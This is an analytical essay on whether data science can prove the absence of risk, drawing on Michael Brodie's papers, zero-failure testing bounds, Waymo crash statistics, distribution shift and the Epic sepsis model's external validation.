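# Why data science cannot prove the absence of risk, and what must come from outside it

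## The argument and its terms

Data science uses computation to find patterns in data and draw conclusions about the world from them. Banks use it to predict which borrowers will default, and hospitals use it to look for signs of disease on scans. Its conclusions are uncertain, and acting on a wrong one can harm people. In *A data science axiology* (2023), an essay on the field's value and dangers, the Harvard computer scientist Michael Brodie wrote that no technique can prove the absence of risk in a data science result, or even estimate the risk in a specific case. Before anyone relies on a result, somebody must therefore establish a plausible explanation of how the analysis produced it and an acceptable interpretation of what it means. Most of that work, in his view, takes place outside data science.

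How much this claims depends on what "risk" and "safe" mean, and safety engineers have standard definitions of both.

### Harm, risk and safety

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) is a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write technical standards. It defines harm as injury or other damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people encounter the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. Safety is the absence of intolerable risk, and a risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given setting, based on their society's current values. In the guide, "tolerable" and "acceptable" mean the same thing.

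Under these definitions, a safe product still carries some risk. ISO/IEC discourage using "safe" as a descriptive adjective where it adds no information, because readers may take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

Lawmakers and judges have taken a similar view. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the terms of the European Union's AI Act, gives risk the same two parts. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the Commission's *Article 9* requires measures that reduce the residual risk to a level that someone judges acceptable, which need not be zero. In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a workplace limit on exposure to benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, based on assumptions about how many cases of leukaemia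 this might prevent. The Court held that the agency had to find the workplaces unsafe before lowering the limit, and that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk.

Let *p* be the probability of harm and *s* its severity, and for simplicity take the risk to be *p* × *s*. A claim of "no risk" from a harmful kind of error means that *p* is exactly zero. A claim of "acceptably safe" means that *p* × *s* is at most *t*, a limit above zero that people have chosen. The second claim is weaker, so someone who fails to prove that *p* is zero may still have good evidence that it is small enough to keep the risk within *t*.

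Brodie's point about proving the absence of risk therefore isn't specific to data science, since nobody can prove that a bridge or a vaccine is free of risk either. His point about estimation matters more, because nobody can compare the risk with *t* without an estimate of *p*.

### A classifier for head scans

In an invented example, a hospital wants software that rules out brain bleeds on head scans, so that doctors can turn first to the patients whose scans it has not cleared. A developer trains a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, on old scans that radiologists have labelled. The program computes a score between 0 and 1 for each new scan and labels the scan "no bleed" if the score is below a cut-off. The developer then tests the program on 3,000 scans that each show a bleed, and it misses none of them.

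The program may clear the scan of a patient who has a bleed, and the patient may then wait too long for treatment. The severity of this harm is clear, since the patient could die or be permanently disabled. The hospital still has to decide whether 3,000 scans without a miss are enough evidence to judge its probability.

### From the domain problem and back

Brodie's *Defining data science* (2023), published a few weeks before the essay on value, divides problem solving into five steps.

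The first is translation. Analysts start from the domain problem, a question about the world, and turn it into one or more problems that a computer can solve with data. In the hospital, "does this patient have a brain bleed?" becomes something like "does this image resemble the images that radiologists labelled as bleeds?" These questions differ because if the radiologists overlooked small bleeds in the old scans, a program can match their labels perfectly and still miss small bleeds. Brodie calls the correspondence that people draw between the domain and the analysis the domain-analysis map. Drawing it takes deep knowledge of both medicine and data analysis, and it may link one domain problem to many analytical ones. He counts 32 for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

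Next the analysts choose a computational method, gather and prepare a dataset, and train the method by fitting its parameters to the data, often over thousands or millions of passes, until the output meets their requirements. They usually try several methods and datasets. The result is a trained model. Brodie warns that preparing the data can do damage. Correcting errors improves a dataset, but removing records also removes any patterns that only those records contained. If a developer discards blurred scans, the classifier is never trained on what a bleed looks like in a blurred scan.

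In the third step, people work out an explanation of how the model produced its result and an interpretation of what the result means for the domain problem. They use the explanation to check that the software carried out the intended analysis. For the classifier, an explanation might be that the score is low because no region of the image has the brightness of fresh blood, and not because the scan came from a clinic where bleeds are rare. An interpretation might be that a low score means the patient has no bleed that needs treatment tonight. Either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, the program might respond to the right features of the image, but a patient with a low score could still have a bleed too small for the scanner to show. Brodie asks only that the explanation be plausible, which is weaker than asking that it be faithful, meaning true of the model.

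He considers this step easy for older statistical methods, but he finds no technical solution for AI-based methods, only engineering techniques that help people judge how uncertain a result is.

The fourth step is to apply the model to data not used to develop it, such as a new patient's scan. This computation is routine, and its output, say a score of 0.02, is the data science result.

The fifth step applies the 0.02 back to the patient's case. Brodie calls this the most critical step, and he finds no technical means for it in data science. The people who design, develop and use the system are wholly responsible for demonstrating that its results are safe and reliable, and they often do so only after the fact. His account therefore leaves two technical gaps, one at the third step for AI-based methods and one at the fifth.

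Brodie (2024), in *A framework for understanding data science*, reworked this scheme and gave a larger role to the result specification, the stated bounds that an answer must meet before anyone uses it. The hospital might require, for instance, that the classifier miss no more than one bleed in a thousand. Two links then need support from outside data science. Somebody has to verify that the answer to the medical question meets the specification and that the training addressed the intended question. Brodie holds that even a result that meets the specification during development cannot be relied on to meet it in practice.

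Brodie also separates two sources of danger. First, a model may perform the wrong analysis or perform the right one incorrectly. Developers can reduce this danger somewhat with guardrails, which are constraints on the output that they find by trial and cannot guarantee. Second, people may cause harm when they apply a result, even a correct one. A doctor who takes a correct "no bleed" to mean that the patient is uninjured may overlook a fractured skull. Brodie holds that nobody can address this second danger within data science, and he seems plainly right, because the harm depends on what the doctor does with the output.

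### Conventional and AI-based methods

Much of this applies fully only to AI-based methods. *Defining data science* lists mathematics, simulation, databases and statistics as conventional methods, along with some AI techniques such as decision trees. People design these methods to meet specific requirements and can explain what they do. Brodie's example is weather forecasting, where experts build, explain and interpret the models. AI-based methods, which include machine learning and its more demanding branch, deep learning, emerged in the 1990s and now dominate the field. He calls them inscrutable because nobody knows what analysis the trained model performs.

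Brodie distinguishes the two groups by who does the learning, people in one and algorithms in the other. His list does not quite fit this distinction, because an algorithm fits a decision tree to data just as it fits a neural network. A small tree is like a weather model in that a person can read it.

The difference limits how much of the argument depends on the model being inscrutable, because a model that can be fully explained may still be built on unrepresentative data. Suppose the hospital's developer replaces the neural network with a small decision tree. A radiologist could then follow every branch and say exactly why the program cleared a given scan, but she still would not know whether the scans used to build the tree resemble those of the patients who come in tonight.

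### The argument in order

Brodie never sets his reasoning out as a proof. Put together from the three papers, it runs as follows.

1. A data analysis examines a dataset, and not the phenomenon that the dataset describes.
2. Nobody can prove that the dataset represents the phenomenon. Important features may be missing from it, and a pattern may be more or less common in it than in the whole population.
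3. AI-based models are inscrutable, and no theory exists with which to prove that a trained model is accurate, robust or reliable.
4. From 1, 2 and 3: no technique within data science can prove that a result is free of risk.
5. Also from 1, 2 and 3: no technique within data science can estimate the risk in a specific case.
6. People should use a result where it could cause harm only if someone has shown that the risk lies within acceptable bounds.
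7. From 4, 5 and 6: before such use, someone must establish a plausible explanation and an acceptable interpretation, mostly by means outside data science.

The premises are not equally well supported. It is true almost by definition that analysts work on data. On representativeness, *A data science axiology* calls it "unknown and improbable" that a dataset mirrors the full population. It gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which Black Americans were 1.3 times as likely as white Americans to become infected, and Hispanic Americans 2.4 times as likely. Despite worldwide attention to the disease, no dataset held enough information to explain why. The example illustrates missing features well, but it does not show that every dataset lacks something that matters, whatever the purpose.

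Brodie's "no free lunch conjecture" comes closest to a general argument. It extends a theorem by Wolpert and Macready that, under certain conditions, no single algorithm is best for every problem. Brodie conjectures that no observational dataset is optimal for analyzing a phenomenon either. He presents this as an intuition from a career working with data and grants that nobody can prove it. Even if true, the conjecture would not settle whether data science can prove the absence of risk, because a dataset that is not optimal can still be good enough to keep the risk below a chosen limit.

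The premise about inscrutability describes the present state of knowledge. Brodie leaves open whether the inscrutability is permanent, and he thinks a few decades of research may contribute to a theory of data science. The premise therefore better supports the claim that nobody can prove the absence of risk now than the claim that nobody ever can.

The essay states its two central conclusions, 4 and 5, in a single sentence, without deriving them. The conclusion about absence of risk is easier to derive. If the world may contain kinds of cases that the dataset lacks, the model may fail on some of them, and nothing in the dataset rules that out. This argument does not depend on inscrutability. The conclusion about estimates requires a further premise, for instance that people can estimate the risk in a case only if they know how closely it resembles the data and how the model treats it. Brodie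 does not state one. He writes that no technique can prove the absence of risks "let alone" estimate them in specific cases, as if failure at the first task made failure at the second more certain. But proving absence is the more demanding task, because anyone who could prove that a result carries no risk in any case would already have an estimate for each case, namely zero. An estimate may therefore be possible even if such a proof is not.

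The same sentence is broader than the rest of the argument needs. It covers all techniques for creating explanations and interpretations, which Brodie has just said people typically establish outside data science. Taken literally, it implies that laboratory tests and expert judgement cannot prove the absence of risk either, so their purpose must be to show only that the risk is acceptable.

### The uses he rules out

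Brodie concludes that some problems are entirely unsuitable for data science. One is predicting failures at nuclear power plants, because every dataset about them holds too little information. Another is any medical problem where a patient's life is at stake and people will tolerate no risk at all.

The nuclear example concerns evidence, so more or better data could in principle change the verdict, whereas the medical example concerns what people will tolerate, and no amount of data would help. Taken literally, though, the medical example excludes far more than software, since a radiologist who reads a head scan unaided can also miss a bleed. If every product and procedure keeps some residual risk, no doctor could make a decision for which no risk is acceptable, whatever the method.

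Brodie does not exclude data science from medicine either, so the head-scan classifier is not ruled out from the start. *A data science axiology* lists medical imaging among the tasks in which data science often exceeds human performance, and in 2024 Brodie described AI systems that assist doctors with assessments and treatment plans. If the hospital accepts some small rate of missed bleeds, as it must when people read the scans, it then has to determine whether the evidence shows that the classifier stays below that rate.

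### Estimates for a class and for a single case

Brodie's statements conflict on whether anyone can estimate the risk. *Defining data science* allows that standard models with a demonstrated record can help to provide "probabilistic estimates of uncertainty and risks" in practice. His example is foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. In the later essay, the section with the central claim opens by saying that risks are difficult to evaluate or bound, which is milder than how it ends. Further on he writes that the nature of the application gives an idea of the extent of the risk, and contrasts a film recommendation with a medical treatment. From that comparison the hospital can judge how bad an error would be but not how often one will occur, and an estimate of the risk needs both.

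Most of the conflict disappears if the estimates are about a class of cases and the denial is about a single case. The test on 3,000 scans is evidence about how often the classifier misses a bleed in scans like those tested. Suppose tonight's patient is 84, takes blood thinners and moved her head in the scanner. The classifier may do worse on scans like hers, and the test may have included few or none of them. The rate for the class is a fair estimate for her only if she is typical of it, and the test result alone cannot establish that she is.

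Brodie does not draw this distinction himself, and his wording fits it imperfectly. By "specific cases" he may mean whole applications rather than individual patients, since his next sentence is about nuclear plants. In a 2024 passage he even seems to reverse the distinction, writing that people can demonstrate by outside means that a result meets its specification, but only for specific instances of a problem and never for all of them. The two positions are compatible if the demonstration is a direct check. A second scan or an operation can reveal whether this patient had a bleed, whatever the classifier's score was. But until the next patient is checked directly too, the hospital has only that patient's score and the record of 3,000 scans without a miss.

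## What a test without failures shows

A classifier that catches every bleed on 3,000 scans may still miss one occasionally, because a test of that size can easily contain no example of a rare failure. Simple probability gives an upper limit on how often the classifier could miss a bleed.

### From no misses to an upper bound

Let *p* now stand for the probability that the classifier misses the bleed on any one scan. It catches each bleed with probability 1 − *p* and, if the scans are independent, all *n* bleeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of a perfect score on 3,000 scans would be less than one in a trillion. With a miss rate of 0.01%, it would be about 74%. The perfect score therefore all but rules out a miss rate of 1% but is hardly evidence against one of 0.01%.

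By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 scans the bound is 0.1%, or ten misses among 10,000 bleeds. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the 95% and 99% versions for engineers who assess safety-critical programs.

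If the hospital will accept no more than one missed bleed in a thousand, the test passes at 95% confidence with five scans to spare. Passing at 99% confidence would take about 4,600 scans without a miss. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the same number for a nuclear protection system that may fail at most once in a thousand demands. A single miss among the 3,000 scans would have raised the 95% upper bound on the miss rate to about 0.16%, and the classifier would have failed.

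"95% confidence" that the miss rate is below 0.1% means that if the rate were any higher, a test of this size would turn up at least one miss more than 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about how likely different rates were before the test.

The bound never reaches zero, because 3/*n* is above zero for any *n*. At any miss rate above zero, a perfect score is possible, and more scans only make it less likely. Three million bleeds without a miss would still be compatible with a miss rate of one in a million. Brodie is therefore right that such a test cannot prove the absence of risk. It can show that the risk is below a chosen limit, but a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many scans.

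### One failure in a billion hours

For some systems, the permitted failure rate is too low to verify by testing. A commonly quoted requirement for critical electronics on civil aircraft is less than one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, find this reasonable, since it leaves about one chance in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure in 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines running at once.

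Also in 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argued that no statistical method gets around this. Statistics apply to software, they explained, because the outside world supplies its inputs in an unpredictable order, so failures arrive at random even though a program doesn't wear out and is either correct or incorrect on a given input. Their example is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Someone testing a single machine would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure.

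Developers could instead try to extrapolate by testing a program, fixing each bug they find, and fitting a curve to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli did this with data on one program and calculated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If the versions fail independently, a modest failure rate for each gives a tiny failure rate for the system. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A feasible test cannot establish independence either. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours,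 which is far too often, a test lasting 100 years would probably contain none.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from a similar review. They found that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough. They also showed, in a result Littlewood restated in 2000, that a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without a failure. If every failure rate is treated as equally likely at the start, the chance of surviving a further *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), or one half when *s* equals *t*. On the same assumption, the hospital's chance of getting through its next 3,000 bleeds without a miss is about 50%.

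These results concern what people can demonstrate before a system goes into use. Littlewood points out that airliners have since built up service records that bear out their makers' claims. The results also apply only to extreme targets. Butler and Finelli accept that people can measure moderate failure rates, and even very low ones if a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run through them quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 1.3 years instead of a million. The head-scan classifier is closer to this case, because a computer can process stored scans quickly and one miss in a thousand is a modest target. The main difficulty is finding enough scans that certainly show a bleed.

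### Driving without a death

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, uses this rate to calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

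Human drivers would have had about three deaths over 275 million miles. Under the 3/*n* rule, a record without failures gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below the accepted rate once the accepted rate would have produced three failures. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a test on injuries needs only a few million miles without one. But Kalra and Paddock's figures are for cars that never fail. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, researchers would need to observe 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles.

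The calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before its first mile on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to use that knowledge. In Bayesian statistics, people start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as results come in. A full prior contains more detail than anyone can justify, and when failures are few, the unjustified detail can determine the result. The paper therefore uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only one or two things about the failure rate and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

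In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. If the car then drives without a death, the least favourable prior is one that assigns a 90% chance to the car being exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance to it being slightly worse than a human driver. The odds in favour of the safer car start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Over 69 million miles, the safer car would have a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the worse car a 47% chance. A clean record is about 2.1 times as likely with the safer car, so it raises the odds to 19 to 1. The car therefore needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

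The reduction therefore depends on the prior, which the assessor has to justify without using the same miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simulations and on backup systems that use no machine learning, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify a system like that by conventional means. In a longer version of the work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) add that the 90% could start from the proportion of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved free of safety faults. They have no such figure for cars, and the 2019 paper describes supporting a strong enough prior as an unsolved problem. This supports Brodie's view that some of the evidence has to come from outside the data.

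A single death also greatly increases the number of miles the method requires. With the same prior, it takes about 186 million miles without a death to show that the death rate is below 4.12 per billion miles, but 3.9 billion miles if one person dies. No number of miles without a death can show that the car is more than 100 times safer than a human driver, because nothing in the assessor's prior supports that claim.

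### What driverless cars have shown since

In 2016 these distances were hypothetical. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes safety data for five metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in those areas without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

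| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row comes from about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about eight crashes, which is still more than 85% below 58. Chance matters less in the other rows, which involve roughly 80 crashes with airbag deployments and 180 with injuries.

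Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta and reports a 100% reduction for each, but the evidence is much stronger in some cities than in others. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over Waymo's 67 million miles in Los Angeles. Since a record of zero is compatible with a true average of up to three, it supports a reduction of at least 70%. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no serious crashes there about 15% of the time, so Waymo's record in Atlanta is weak evidence that it is safer.

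People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo does not correct the human rates in the other two rows, which probably makes it look slightly worse than it should. However, the human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the table doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive driver. The table also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

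Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 68% reduction in crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police, and an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The researchers judged from each crash report whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and counted 64 crashes that met this standard. Their check was not fully independent because the mileage came from Waymo, as companies have no duty to publish how far their cars drive.

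The evidence on deaths alone is much thinner. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). A comparison that ignores fault would have to count his death, whether or not the Waymo could have avoided it. The first row of the table includes fatal crashes, so it is some evidence that deaths are rarer too, provided that Waymo's few serious crashes are not unusually deadly.

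People have estimated the risk of an AI-based system, at least for injuries, well enough to compare it with a limit. If Brodie's "specific cases" are whole applications, such as driving in these cities, the crash records count against his claim, unless he would class them as evidence from outside data science. The records do not contradict his claim if he means a single trip.

### New software and new cities

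Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools them because splitting them into smaller groups would give less certain results. The pooled record reflects the average performance of past versions, weighted towards recent ones. It may not reflect the performance of the version on the road today, depending on how the software has changed.

Littlewood recommends caution, because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount and the earlier record cannot rule that out. The conservative course is to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the experience gained since. This rule is severe for cars. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a June update (Waymo, 2026). At 4 million, a new version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and its developers would probably have replaced it by then.

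Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise in the 2020 paper. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor had the same 90% prior confidence in it as before. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no further test. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. The requirement is so high because the strong prior was about the old version. The assessor believes only that the new one is probably no worse, and removing a one-in-five doubt takes many miles.

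The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. In Waymo's longer record, injury crashes are down by at least 65% in all five areas. Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher whom Waymo quotes in its June update, regards this consistency as support for the conclusions. It is also a reason to expect a good result in another city that resembles these five areas, none of which gets much snow.

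### The assumptions behind the bound

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the cases are independent, the system stays the same, somebody notices every failure, and the cases encountered in use resemble those in the test. The bound does not show whether these conditions hold.

Suppose the hospital's 3,000 scans came from 300 patients, ten scans each. If the program tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test contains closer to 300 independent cases than 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.1% towards 1%. If the developer retrains the program after the test, the bound applies only to the old version.

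Unnoticed failures are harder to guard against. Ladkin requires that testers detect every failure, including any that other failures hide. The hospital's test contains only bleeds that radiologists found, so it offers no evidence about the bleeds they overlooked. If they overlook one bleed in fifty and the classifier misses them all, its true miss rate is at least 2%, twenty times the bound.

Test conditions can also differ from use in ways that nobody expects. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. He also describes programs in which a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, and the normal function then fails. The supplier's records usually contain no such episodes. But if that combination occurs now and then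 in a customer's plant, the program will keep failing there, even though the customer's inputs differ from the supplier's in only that respect.

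## Why test data may not represent the cases met in use

Suppose that 5% of the hospital's brain bleeds appear on images from a type of scanner that the developer's test did not include. With no misses on 3,000 scans, the test puts the classifier's miss rate at no more than 0.1%, but only for the types of scanner it covered. On the new type, the classifier could miss every bleed. The test therefore allows an overall miss rate of up to

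0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

This is about 50 times what the hospital accepts, and another three million scans from the old scanners would lower it only to 5.0%. The classifier is unlikely to perform this badly if the new scanner produces similar images, but the hospital would need an engineer or a further test to find out whether it does.

### Distribution shift

The new scanner is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases in training or testing and those in use. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it makes few errors on the training cases. If none of those cases resemble the new scanner's images, training does not ensure correct output for those images. Performance can also fall without any new kind of case. If the classifier misses small bleeds more often than large ones, its miss rate will be higher in a hospital where a larger share of bleeds are small.

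Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how a model's performance changed between hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

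A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on X-rays from the NIH. The AUC of a network trained on NIH X-rays fell from 0.750 on new NIH images to 0.695 on those from Mount Sinai. Neither network did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana, but these included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop.

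### Shortcut learning

A model may also fail elsewhere because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in data like its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

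Rules based on position, shape or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have sorted the training pictures correctly, so nothing in those pictures showed that shape was the intended feature. Testing on similar pictures cannot distinguish these rules, however many pictures are used.

Zech and colleagues found signs that a network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH was using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733.

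The researchers trained another network to recognize hospitals, and it correctly identified the hospital source of 99.95% of the NIH images. This shows that the images contain information about where they came from, but not that the pneumonia network used it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, recommends testing whether a model relies on a suspected cue by changing the cue while keeping the medical content the same.

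Zech and colleagues ran a similar test by selecting groups of patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on the two hospitals' images but not in Indiana. This is much better evidence that the network relied on which hospital an image came from.

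Developers can sometimes remove a shortcut once they suspect it. In an experiment described in the 2026 review, Zhang altered the internal features of a model for analyzing tissue samples. This lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

### Underspecification

Two models with the same training data and the same test score may behave differently on cases outside the test. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours one over another. Similarly, a training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test. Which one the developer gets may depend on the random starting values of the parameters.

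D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

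They also trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The researchers calculated that chance would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time, even though small samples vary more by chance and the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test.

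Shortcuts and underspecification can occur together, but they are different problems. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would therefore have scored worse on those data, and retraining would probably produce the same flaw. With underspecification, a sound model may be among those with the best score, but the developer cannot tell from the test which one it is.

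The hospital therefore needs to test a retrained classifier again on every type of scanner, even if the data and code are unchanged. A good result on one unfamiliar scanner is also limited evidence that the classifier will work on another. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a study of the same problem, warns that a model can do well on shifted data by accident.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

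Researchers at the University of Michigan then carried out an external validation, a test on patients outside the developer's data. Their 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared the scores with later evidence of sepsis, which occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

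The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model also identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. But the model had learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize and when, and a hospital needs a warning before then. In Brodie's terms, the error was in translating the domain problem into data.

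Differences between patients also affected the model's performance. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65. One of the studies covered nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

The model used logistic regression rather than a neural network. Logistic regression is a conventional statistical method that computes a risk from a weighted sum of a patient's data. The case therefore supports the earlier point that a model can fail on new patients even when people can understand how it works.

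### Later medical systems

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. The new version was better at every site, and its results were consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported.

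The model still behaved differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot make reliable predictions for them. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

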